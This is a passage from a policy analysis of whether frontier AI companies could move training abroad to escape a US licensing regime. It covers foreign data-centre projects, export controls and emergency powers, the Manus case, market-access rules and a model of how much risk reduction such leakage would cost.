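| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 500 megawatts | 2030 |
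| DataVolt, Neom, Saudi Arabia | 300 megawatts, then 1.5 gigawatts | 2028, then about 2031 |
| Fluidstack, France | 1 gigawatt | 2028 |
| Sesterce, eastern France | 600 megawatts, then 1.2 gigawatts | 2028, then 2030 |
| EU AI Gigafactories | Not settled | 2028 at the earliest |

The European projects are less certain. In early 2026, Leicht described Fluidstack's campus as still at the memorandum of understanding stage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that by June, more than a year after the European Commission announced its AI Gigafactories, it had delayed the formal call for proposals and nobody had started building. In the six months after the Commission received its first expressions of interest, OpenAI went from receiving its first chips at Abilene to running about 100,000 there.

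Hosts also have to keep up with the growth of the largest data centres. The record for power at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continues, a site that matches today's largest but opens two years from now will have about a fifth of the power of the record holder. It could train a model as large as today's best, which might worry an American regulator, but it would not attract a developer that wants to stay at the frontier.

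Abu Dhabi's campus is the exception, because five gigawatts would be enormous even by 2030 standards. But American companies will help run it and it depends on American chips, so the US government has considerable influence over it. It is also within range of Iran, whose military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war would leave the Emirates slightly behind the United States as a place to build, and a long one would leave them 7.8% behind.

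### Leicht's case against poaching a laboratory

In Leicht's view, Europeans who hoped to attract Anthropic had misunderstood what a frontier developer is. They pictured a group of clever engineers who might prefer Paris to San Francisco. Leicht calls such companies "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", and compares what Anthropic had on order with what Europe could offer:

- Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at a 2.2-gigawatt campus, more capacity from Google, and a separate $50 billion deal for data centres.
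- All the public AI supercomputers in the EU's joint programme together had roughly 57,000 chips.

The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a company's private supply against only Europe's public machines, and the chips differ in power. But Europe's private data centres are too small to close an eighteenfold gap.

Leicht's second point is that if Anthropic moved to Europe, it would have to restart its preparations to sell shares to the public. OpenAI would then go public first, and the first large AI company to do so could expect the most eager investors. Anthropic might end up with what Leicht calls "a lukewarm listing in late 2027" in London. It would be especially reluctant to lose time because it believes that the next few years will decide who leads in AI.

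Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and data centres in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Private investment in AI is nearly ten times as high in the United States as in the EU, The Recursive reports.

Even so, money looks like a weaker tie than chips. Investors can buy shares in a company on another continent, and foreign companies often list in New York, as the British chip designer Arm did in 2023. A developer that moved could try to do the same, although the US government might make that difficult. The advantage of listing first also disappears once the company has listed. The Gulf states, unlike most of Europe, have sovereign wealth funds that could pay for a lot of construction. American investors would mostly object to the company losing the American chips and customers that make it valuable.

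### Leicht's case for moving gradually

If American developers expanded into allied democracies a step at a time, as Leicht would like, the host countries would gain some leverage over Washington, more reliable access to the best models, and tax revenue to replace the income tax they would lose if AI took over many jobs. Leicht suggests that Canada and European countries, ideally with Britain, ask developers what they want and make a joint offer. It could include:

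- long government contracts, including for national security
- investment from pension funds and sovereign wealth funds
- exemptions from copyright and data protection law, so that developers can train as freely as in America
- quick permits for data centres and their power plants
- corporate tax rates that compete with American ones

The exemptions for training matter most for a licence. Leicht fears that without them developers would open large sites abroad but keep all their important work at home. For an American regulator, that outcome would be harmless, because foreign data centres that only run models for customers do not help anyone train an unlicensed one. If the hosts also attract training, American developers will have somewhere to do a restricted run, with their own staff already in place, whether or not anyone had a licence in mind when building the sites.

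Leicht is not trying to help companies escape regulation, and his proposed hosts are democracies that might supervise training well. Whether American risk rose would depend on their rules. But a host that competes for developers by offering exemptions and speed may be reluctant to add a strict licence of its own.

### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

Leicht also advised against public offers. The US government knew that Anthropic could not leave, so an offer would give the company no bargaining power. Anthropic would also have to refuse it loudly to avoid looking disloyal.

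In late June 2026, while foreigners were cut off from Anthropic's best models, Austria's government released a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, proposing that the EU consider hosting the company, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). A German-language report, *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026), rated the chances of this happening as slim.

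The Commerce Department ended its directive within days of the letter, which removed the immediate reason for the proposal. Anthropic still had its headquarters in San Francisco that autumn. But Austria had asked the EU only to explore the idea, so whether the headquarters moved is a demanding test of the letter's effect. A larger European office or a European data centre would be a more realistic result.

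Critics had long said that the EU's AI Act would drive developers away, but as The Recursive points out, the appeal from Europe's supporters presented predictable law as a reason to come. Binance had likewise chosen Malta for its new rules on cryptocurrency. If developers value predictability that much, a clear American licence might drive fewer of them away than the improvised controls of June 2026 did. But The Recursive doubts that Europe could offer real independence, since a company that moved its offices and legal headquarters would still rely on American chips and cloud providers, and the US government could keep its power over the company by controlling either one.

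### Whether researchers stay

The best evidence on researchers concerns people who had several reasons to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started from a sample of 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones, and 3 were elsewhere.

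In between, the American government had delayed visas and discussed banning Chinese students, and prosecutors had brought cases, many of which collapsed, against Chinese scientists. Chinese companies had also become good enough to offer frontier work at home. In earlier years, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate had stayed long term, so the pressure seems to have made little difference to this group. The group had only 100 people, though, so the true rate of staying could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%.

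A head count may also understate the loss, because a single departure can do more for a foreign competitor than dozens of ordinary ones. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left for China, founded Moonshot AI there in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American startups now build on Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi.

The flow of AI researchers into the United States, however, has fallen sharply, according to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field. The conference data also show a shift away from American institutions, which employed 59% of the NeurIPS authors sampled in 2019 and 42% in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang think that more Chinese researchers are staying in China.

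Retention can stay high while arrivals fall, because the two describe different people. If 13% of a group leave over six years, about 2.3% leave each year. At that rate, a country with 1,000 researchers loses 23 a year, so with 100 arrivals a year it grows by 77. If arrivals drop to 20, it shrinks by three a year, even though the researchers already there are no more likely to leave. New researchers, like new data centres, can go elsewhere while existing ones stay. Established researchers have mortgages, children at school and colleagues they like, whereas a student in Beijing choosing a doctoral programme has none of these in America yet.

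None of this shows how researchers would respond to a licensing requirement. The 87 who stayed put up with much unpleasantness, but they could keep doing the work they had come for. A licensing requirement that stopped some of that work would weaken one of their main reasons for staying. It would probably not stop much of it, because a researcher whose employer could not get a licence for one model could move to an employer that had one, or work on smaller models. Most stem-cell biologists who disliked the federal limits found similar ways to stay.

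### If AI does more of the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the programming and research at frontier developers. If that continues, a company could do the same work with fewer people and move more easily. Redwood Research's argument that a developer could not quietly relocate hundreds or thousands of staff would be much weaker if fifty were enough. A host country would also no longer need a large local pool of engineers like the one that has helped keep new laboratories near San Francisco.

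The AI systems that replaced those engineers would need chips to run on, in addition to the chips used for training. A developer's output would then depend more on its compute, and since most compute is in the United States, the developer's tie to the country might become stronger overall. Leicht's phrase about thin wrappers would be more accurate than it was in 2026.

Two things could weaken that conclusion. First, chips are getting better at running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Capacity for running them grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. A foreign data centre of a given size could therefore support more AI research each year, even if it remained too small for the largest training runs. Research on better training methods might move abroad first, while the largest runs stay in America.

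The second is that the remaining people could become more valuable. If AI handles the routine work, a developer's progress may depend on a few dozen researchers who choose what to try and can tell when the results are wrong. A rival or a foreign government could recruit those people much more easily than a whole company, and they could do far more on arrival if someone gave them chips and a capable model. A good open-weight model, which anyone can download, would give them a start, but they would do better with the model they had been using at home. That model could do more work abroad than anything else the developer owns, and it is also the easiest to carry, because its files fit on a few hard drives.

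## Whether governments can stop an exit or regulate across the border

A government that wants to enforce a licence can try to stop developers from leaving, or it can write rules that still apply to them abroad. Someone could carry a copy of a frontier model out of the United States in their luggage, but the rest of the company could not leave so easily, because chip suppliers, banks and foreign landlords all depend on permissions that the US government can withdraw. American powers to block an exit are strong, but they work much better against a company that leaves openly than against a single training run in a rented foreign data centre.

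### The powers a president already has

Redwood Research argues that frontier developers probably cannot move all their chips, staff, money and trained models out of American reach. It expects the public to react to such a move as if Lockheed Martin had announced it was relocating to Canada.

The president could block such a move without asking Congress. Under the export control rules, shipping a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it, so a developer would need permission to move its own machines abroad. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 also lets a president who has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. This could affect even a company that left every chip behind, because it would still need a foreign building, bank and suppliers.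 Wilfully breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

Export controls are probably the more reliable of these powers. Few companies would try to ship a working cluster abroad, so most would need access to new chips. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and need never enter the United States, but American rules can still apply to them because the factories use American equipment and software. In 2020 the Commerce Department used that dependence to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made outside the United States. A departing developer under the same restrictions would need a supply chain free of American technology, and nobody has one for the most advanced chips.

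This power has limits. The Trump administration has been fairly relaxed about chip exports. Redwood Research replies that selling chips abroad makes money for American companies, while letting a developer leave does not, and that a government can stop selling chips later but cannot easily bring a company back. That explains why a president might treat the two differently, but a ban would still come too late for chips already running in Abu Dhabi.

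IEEPA is a less certain basis for stopping an exit. The threat has to come largely from outside the country, and this one would start with an American company's decision to leave. Redwood Research expects courts to read that condition broadly, as they have before. But the act exempts "information or informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A departing developer could argue that a trained model is information too. In 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research considers that ruling irrelevant because tariffs are taxes and not prohibitions, which seems right, but the same reasoning would not rule out the TikTok decisions, which concerned prohibitions.

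### Whether the law covers model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Redwood Research assumes that taking weights abroad would be illegal, but one objection is that export law does not generally cover them.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply, and no general control on weights seems to have replaced it.

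But the Commerce Department can act without a general rule. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic placed controls on two named models, and the company complied at once. The objection is therefore right about ordinary law, but a president could change a particular company's position in a day. The directive seems to have ended before any court considered whether the department had the authority to issue it.

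A letter also works only if officials send it before the weights leave. They had a reason to write to Anthropic because it had just released a model, but they might not know about a model that a developer had finished training and not announced. Export rules mostly do not apply to software that anyone can freely download, so a developer that legally published its weights would permanently remove them from export control.

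### Leaving in name and renting American chips

A company could also move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting data centres in the United States, so it would not need to ship hardware overseas or have a cluster there. Export law has not traditionally covered the remote use of software, although the November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese developers rent in South-East Asia suggests this may be changing.

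A company that moved its headquarters abroad but kept training its models in the United States would gain little independence, because, as Redwood Research points out, the US government could still act through its cloud providers. The move would also do little to avoid a training licence requirement, since the training would still happen in the United States. It could help against a law that applies to a company because of where it has its headquarters.

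A developer that stays at home and rents a foreign cluster for one unlicensed training run is a greater threat to a regulator than one that moves abroad. Most of the obstacles Redwood Research describes disappear, since nobody emigrates, no chips cross a border and the company keeps its bank accounts.

Congress could regulate American companies' training runs abroad, which would be more direct than blocking exports. It already regulates some of what these companies do in other countries. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for example, has made it a US crime since 1977 for them to bribe foreign officials. Courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a licensing law would have to state that it covers training anywhere by American companies and the subsidiaries they control. Once officials found out about a run, the law would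 be easy to enforce because the company's executives, money and customers would still be in the United States.

The government could also attach conditions to chip sales. Before letting an operator in the Gulf buy a hundred thousand chips, it could require the operator to agree to report large training runs and refuse unlicensed ones. Unlike a rule about American companies, these conditions would cover foreign developers who rented the same site.

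### Escaping with less than everything

Redwood Research's argument about secrecy is most convincing for whole companies. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need millions. Every bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped would also risk prosecution.

Redwood Research thinks that a small group with a copy of the weights would lose its competitive position unless the company had already been far ahead of everyone else, and that a powerful model with no visible training run behind it would look suspicious. Both points are probably correct, but they are about commercial prospects, while a regulator worries about what the model can do. A model a year behind its rivals could still help someone attack a power grid. Suspicion after the fact would not bring the weights back, and American police could arrest only the people they could reach.

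Sanctions would still deter most executives. Nearly every large bank wants to do business in the United States and would refuse to serve a sanctioned company, which would then struggle even to pay salaries. Sanctions would deter people much less if a foreign government was protecting them and paying for the chips.

### How China undid the sale of Manus

The Chinese company Butterfly Effect seems to be the only AI company of any prominence to have moved abroad and then had its home government act against it. It developed Manus, an AI agent that can write code, do market research or prepare a budget. The company built Manus on Western language models and did not train its own.

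In July 2025 Manus closed its Chinese offices, moved its operations to Singapore and re-incorporated its parent company there. According to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), this let it avoid both US restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on how AI start-ups could send intellectual property and capital abroad.

The American company Meta announced in late December that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion and that no Chinese ownership would remain. Chinese officials began looking into the deal in January. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that by March they had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On April 27, 2026, China's main economic planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties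 to withdraw from the deal. The order came under the country's system for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

Meta maintained that the purchase was legal, but it complied. It cut off Manus staff from its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On August 11, Manus announced that it would be independent again and warned some users that they might lose data. On its blog, quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), it blamed "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world".

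Singapore did not object when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. In July Chee Hong Tat, its national development minister, said that China had broken no local laws. China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports that he also said it was for the home country's government to decide whether a technology company could leave for Singapore. Human Progress had suggested Singapore as a refuge for American AI companies, but a developer that moved there against Washington's wishes could not count on Singapore's government to protect it.

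### How far the Manus case carries over

The Manus case shows that a home government can undo a sale worth billions even after the company has moved its offices and place of incorporation abroad. The move did not protect Manus because two founders were in China, where the government could reach them. Meta, the buyer, also risked losing the billions of dollars a year it earns from Chinese advertisers.

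However, China did not stop Manus from moving. The company had been in Singapore for nine months when the order came, and the order concerned its sale to an American buyer. It didn't require Manus to reopen its Chinese offices. If the founders had never sold the company, they might have kept working in Singapore undisturbed. Manus's work continued throughout, whereas a licensing authority aims to stop dangerous work.

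The United States could not copy all of China's methods, because no American law lets officials keep citizens in the country merely because a business deal is under review. But Manus had no data centres and needed no supply of advanced chips, so China lacked the control over computing hardware that matters most in the American case. The analyst Lian Jye Su of Omdia told the Associated Press, in comments that Crellin includes, that the order strongly indicates how China may treat similar sales in future. The order is weaker evidence of what any country would do about a frontier developer that wanted to train models elsewhere.

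### A German company that left freely

In September 2026 the Berlin AI start-up Langdock moved its parent company from the United States to Germany. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) called the move highly unusual and reported that it cost the company millions. *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026) reported that Langdock wants to become a "European hyperscaler", a very large cloud provider, and plans to invest in its own data centre for digital sovereignty.

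There is no sign that the US government tried to stop Langdock's move, and it had little reason to. Langdock was already a Berlin company with an American legal parent, so the move took no frontier research out of the United States. Langdock only had to pay for the move, unlike Manus, which needed a government's consent and did not get it.

A frontier developer would find even the legal part of moving harder. Since 2004, American tax law has generally treated a company that reincorporates abroad as still American if its old shareholders keep at least 80% of it and it does little business in the new country. If Anthropic registered a parent company in Dublin but kept the same shareholders and left its staff in San Francisco, it would generally still be taxed as an American company. Congress could write a similar test into a licensing law, so that a developer could not escape the law just by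 changing its legal domicile.

### Trump's proposed tax on foreign data centres

A government could also let companies leave but make it expensive. On November 20, 2026, President Trump told a news conference that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres in other countries. He then said, "If they do that, they can", but added that they would pay "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he named a proposed data centre in Finland as one he would not allow. His stated reason was that China would otherwise take all the data centres.

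Trump suggested taxing U.S. companies that build data centers overseas, but gave no rate, start date or list of the companies affected, and said he had not yet told his own officials. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, notes that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Democrats had just won Congress in the midterm elections, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). The Supreme Court's tariff ruling makes it harder for Trump to use emergency powers instead. He does not seem to have followed the remark with a bill, an order or further details by early December.

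Such a tax would at least target diversion, which export controls on a departing company mostly miss. It might not need to be very large. On the Carnegie estimates for a 100-megawatt site, a tax of about $1 billion would outweigh both the Emirates' narrow lead and a year's delay in the United States. But if it fell only on American owners, a developer could rent from a Saudi or French company instead. It would also penalise harmless sites. As Bragg's colleague Ina Fried points out, companies need data centres abroad for reliability, for speed and to obey foreign laws on where data must stay.

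The Biden administration had a more workable version in the same January 2025 rule that covered weights. An American cloud company could get general permission to send chips to most of the world if it kept at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. Because this was a condition on exports, it needed no vote in Congress. The limit was loose. The American share of the world's AI compute is nearly three-quarters, so companies could have diverted a good deal of computing power abroad before reaching it. The Trump administration dropped this part of the rule too.

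### Rules for whoever sells in the country

A market-access rule binds anyone who sells in a country, wherever they made the product. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including those based outside the EU. Those companies usually have to appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can hold to account.

The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations pose a "systemic risk". Their providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that they will meet it. They must also test the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a model off the market.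 An American developer that moved to Singapore would still have to follow these rules unless it gave up its European customers.

Sometimes companies follow one market's rules everywhere. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, takes five conditions for this from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2020 book on the EU:

- The market is large enough that companies hate to lose it.
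- The government has the skill and money to enforce its rules.
- Its politicians and voters want strict rules.
- Companies cannot escape the rule by moving whatever it regulates.
- Making one version for everyone is cheaper than making two.

A warning label for Californian customers satisfies the last condition easily, because it costs almost nothing to put the same label on every box. For AI, a company facing a strict rule in one market can follow it everywhere, keep a separate version for that market, or withdraw. Let $R$ be its revenue in the regulated market, $C$ the cost of complying there, $D$ what it would lose elsewhere by following the same rule, and $T$ the cost of keeping two versions. It will follow the rule everywhere if

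$$D < T \quad \text{and} \quad C + D < R$$

Suppose that $R$ is $20 billion, $C$ is $500 million and $D$ is $1 billion, mostly from releasing the model later. If a second version means another training run at $2 billion, the company will make one compliant model for the whole world. If it can split off the second version cheaply, for $100 million, it will keep the stricter one for the regulated market and sell the other everywhere else. (All these figures are invented.)

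Josephson puts the chance that Californian rules would spread at about 80% if they resembled the EU's AI Act, but only about 20% if they applied above a threshold of training compute. One reason for the low figure is this kind of splitting. A developer could save a copy of the model just before it crossed the threshold, sell that copy in California, and keep training the original. The second reason was that few people seemed to want rules for large models, which is much less true now that California has passed SB 53. Splitting remains a problem, although a developer that sold Americans a half-trained model would lose customers to any competitor with a licence for a better one.

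These percentages are one researcher's judgement about a California law. A national American rule would cover a larger market, which firms would find harder to give up.

### Release, training and internal use

Market-access rules for AI, like the FDA's control over drug sales, are most effective against harm that comes from release. They cover relocated companies, training runs on rented hardware and foreign rivals, as long as the developer wants to sell in the country. Their main gap is open-weight models, which people can download from a foreign website even after the developer has withdrawn from the market.

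These rules can also apply to training, though this is less certain. The EU AI Act's duty to notify can apply during training, but the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

Governments have the most difficulty regulating a foreign-trained model when the company uses it only internally. A developer could train an unlicensed model abroad, never sell it, and use it to write code and design experiments for a second, weaker model that it trains under licence and sells to Americans. Conditions of sale would cover only the second model, which meets them. Josephson quotes Bradford making a similar point about human rights, that the EU has little leverage over practices that don't depend on access to European customers.

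| Tool | A developer that leaves | An American developer that rents abroad | A foreign rival | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Cut off new chips | Only through conditions on the host's chips | Strong, except for Chinese chips and chips already abroad | The president |
| Emergency powers | Can freeze its money and deals, if courts agree | Could block the rental | Sanctions | The president |
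| Licence for American companies anywhere | Weak once the company is really foreign | Covers training and internal use | None | Congress |
| Tax on foreign data centres | Little | Only if an American company owns the site | None | Congress |
| Market-access rule | Covers release | Covers release | Covers release | Congress |

Renting computers abroad for a training run is the easiest way around a training licence, but the law can cover it fairly easily. Foreign rivals are the hardest to regulate, because only chip controls and sanctions affect what they train for their own use, and neither works well against a company in China that uses Chinese chips.

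### Whether a government would use these powers

Much of the evidence Redwood Research cites for political will concerns staying ahead in AI. The White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in 2025, both parties have supported limits on chip sales, and Washington has pressed even close allies to comply with its sanctions. A government with those priorities would certainly try to stop a developer from leaving, but it would be much less keen to impose a strict licence that slows its own companies down. President Trump wants data centres to stay in America, but his June order disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing.

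A reckless company that moves abroad would still be a danger, though some politicians who support licensing might be glad to see it go. The Sanders–Casar bill addresses this by pairing its permit system with export controls. But the president runs those controls, so a president who disliked the law could enforce the permit system at home without restricting exports. Congress could prevent that by making the export restrictions mandatory in the same statute.

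Blocking exits also costs American chip makers sales and gives foreign customers more reason to look for other suppliers, as Canada's prime minister urged after the June shutdown. Allies that hoped to host data centres would resent such a block.

Governments can also misuse the power to block an exit. Redwood Research's list of reasons a developer might want to leave includes democratic backsliding and officials who use government power against companies they dislike. A company that can't leave has less protection against either. People who would trust one administration to block exits to protect safety may not trust the next one.

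Exit controls may even encourage founders to leave earlier, because a government can hold on to a frontier developer's chips, contracts and thousands of employees but has little hold over someone with only an idea. Chinese founders who watched what happened to Manus may start their next company in Singapore instead of hiring in Beijing first. American founders who expected both a strict licence and a closed border could start theirs in London or Toronto, and no export control would apply to a company that had never been American.

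## How much risk reduction a national AI licence loses

An AI licence reduces risk less if developers move work abroad, and even less if foreign rivals also expand while American companies wait for permission. The loss also depends on whether the work that moves becomes more or less dangerous. A simple model can combine these effects, but nobody has measured its inputs for AI, so the values below are illustrative unless a source is named. They show what would have to be true for a licence to fail.

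### The model

Set the regulated developers' risk without a licence at 1. This could stand for the yearly chance that one of their models causes a catastrophe, or for the expected number of deaths. Then:

- $e$ is the fraction of risk that the licence removes from work that stays.
- $m$ is the share of the work that moves abroad, through relocation or diversion.
- $r$ is the risk of the moved work compared with the same work done at home without a licence. If $r$ is 2, moving doubles the risk.
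- $s$ is the risk that foreign rivals add because of the licence.

The net reduction in the world's risk is

$$N = e(1 - m) + m(1 - r) - s$$

The first term is the benefit from work that stays. The second is the change in risk from work that escapes the licence, and it is negative when $r$ is above 1. The third is substitution. If everyone stayed and no rival responded, the licence would remove $e$, so the leakage rate is

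$$L = \frac{e - N}{e} = \frac{m\,(r - (1 - e)) + s}{e}$$

The inner bracket compares $r$ with $1 - e$, the risk the same work would have carried under the licence at home.

Climate economists divide the foreign increase by the domestic fall, which gives a different number. A developer that leaves moves its risk from the domestic total to the foreign one, so both the fall and the increase are larger. In the first case below, this ratio would be 22% instead of 14%, although the net reduction is the same.

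### Four cases

| Case | $e$ | $m$ | $r$ | $s$ | Net reduction | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little work moves | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 14% |
| Much moves, to worse conditions | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | About 97% |
| Moving doubles the risk | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Moving halves the risk | 0.5 | Any | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

In the second case, 70% of the work stays at home, and the licence still reduces risk by only 0.01 overall. It reduces risk by 0.21 through the work that stays, but the work that moves adds 0.15 and foreign rivals add 0.05.

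In the third case, each unit of work that leaves costs the 0.5 that the licence would have removed plus another 1 of new risk, so the benefit vanishes once a third has gone. As long as $e + r$ is above 1, the break-even point is

$$m^{*} = \frac{e - s}{e + r - 1}$$

If more than this moves, the licence makes the world more dangerous than having no licence at all.

In the fourth case, the licence loses no risk reduction when developers move, because the obstacles abroad happen to cut risk by exactly as much as the licence would have. If $r$ were lower still, developers leaving would make the public safer.

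### Why moved work could be safer or more dangerous

A developer that moves abroad loses chips and time. It might have to rent a smaller cluster and train a weaker model, and each month of delay gives others longer to prepare for what the model can do. The host may also impose strict rules, as Porton Down did on Walter Gilbert's team. These losses and rules all push $r$ below 1.

But a developer may choose a host country because its officials apply little scrutiny. The herpes vaccine trial on St. Kitts, for example, went ahead without an ethics committee. The developer may also hurry to make up for lost time, and thieves might find it easier to steal a model from a hastily rented data centre than from one the developer has spent years securing. These factors push $r$ above 1.

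Both can apply to the same training run. Suppose that having fewer chips cuts a model's danger by 40%, while haste and poor security raise the remaining danger by half. Then $r$ is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. The run is slightly safer than an unlicensed one at home, but if the licence would have halved the risk, it is 1.8 times as dangerous as a licensed one. Losing compute therefore makes movement harmless only if $r$ falls to $1 - e$ or below, which is harder the better the licence works.

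For a lax host, $r$ probably rises over time. The first runs abroad would have to use whatever chips developers could rent. Once developers had built large sites there, they would no longer be short of compute, and the host's rules might be no stricter.

### How the loss grows over time

Diversion would raise $m$ over time. Suppose the regulated developers start with all their compute at home, their total grows $g$-fold a year, and a share $x$ of each year's new capacity goes abroad. After $n$ years they have added $g^{n} - 1$ units for each one they started with, so the share of the total that is abroad is

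$$x\,\frac{g^{n} - 1}{g^{n}} = x\left(1 - \frac{1}{g^{n}}\right)$$

If $g$ is 3.3 (Emberson's estimate of yearly growth since 2022) and $x$ is 30%, the share abroad is 21% after one year and 27% after two, and it can never pass 30%. If $g$ is 2.6, the slower growth of the past year, the shares are 18% and 26%. The growth rate hardly matters after the second year, because by then nearly all the capacity is new and companies have already chosen where to put it.

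If risk moved in proportion to compute, $m$ would be 0.27 after two years, and the loss in the first case would rise from 14% to 31%. But the two years should be counted from when the foreign sites open, so a licence that took effect in 2027 might lose little of its risk reduction to diversion before 2029, apart from runs on rented chips.

Compute is also only a rough measure of risk. Foreign data centres that only serve customers add nothing to $m$, while one dangerous training run might use a twentieth of a company's chips but account for most of its risk.

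### How close foreign rivals are

Only what rivals do because of the licence counts towards $s$, so a Chinese developer that would have trained the same model anyway adds nothing to it. One way to estimate $s$ is to multiply the rivals' existing risk by the proportional increase the licence causes. If foreign rivals already pose 0.4 times as much risk as the regulated developers and the licence raises the rivals' risk by a tenth, $s$ is 0.04. An increase of half would make $s$ 0.2.

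Rivals who are close behind can win over customers sooner. Epoch AI tracks the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match the best closed models' earlier scores.

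| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | China's GLM-5.2 and the frontier, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
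| Raschka, December 2026 | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier | 93 days |

DeepSeek itself put V4 only three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, which makes GLM, warned that the gap may be widening because American companies keep so many models private (eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*).

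The measured gap between American and Chinese models can depend heavily on the test. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models while costing 40% less, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead may have collapsed. But K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested its hacking ability. A licensing authority worried about cyberattacks should give the hacking result more weight.

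In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between Chinese and US AI at around 3%, the smallest on record. Later that month the testing company Artificial Analysis redesigned its index to include harder software and science tasks and more private questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro had ranked fourth on the old version. On the new one it ranks twelfth, with a score of 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports.

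A shorter lead can add to $s$ even if rivals train nothing extra. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without safeguards. If a licence kept those models from defenders too, the same Chinese release would do more harm.

### Whether customers would switch

Many customers already use Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to a choice of models, Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. They add that Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have also launched products built on Chinese open models.

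OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the shift, because the service suits developers who shop around for models, and the figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A good open model can also go largely unused. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1, and under 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

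Nearly all of this adoption happened while American models were freely available, so price and convenience explain it better than regulation does. A licence would add to $s$ only through customers who switched because of it. And a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines pays the Chinese developer nothing, which limits how much extra research the switch can fund.

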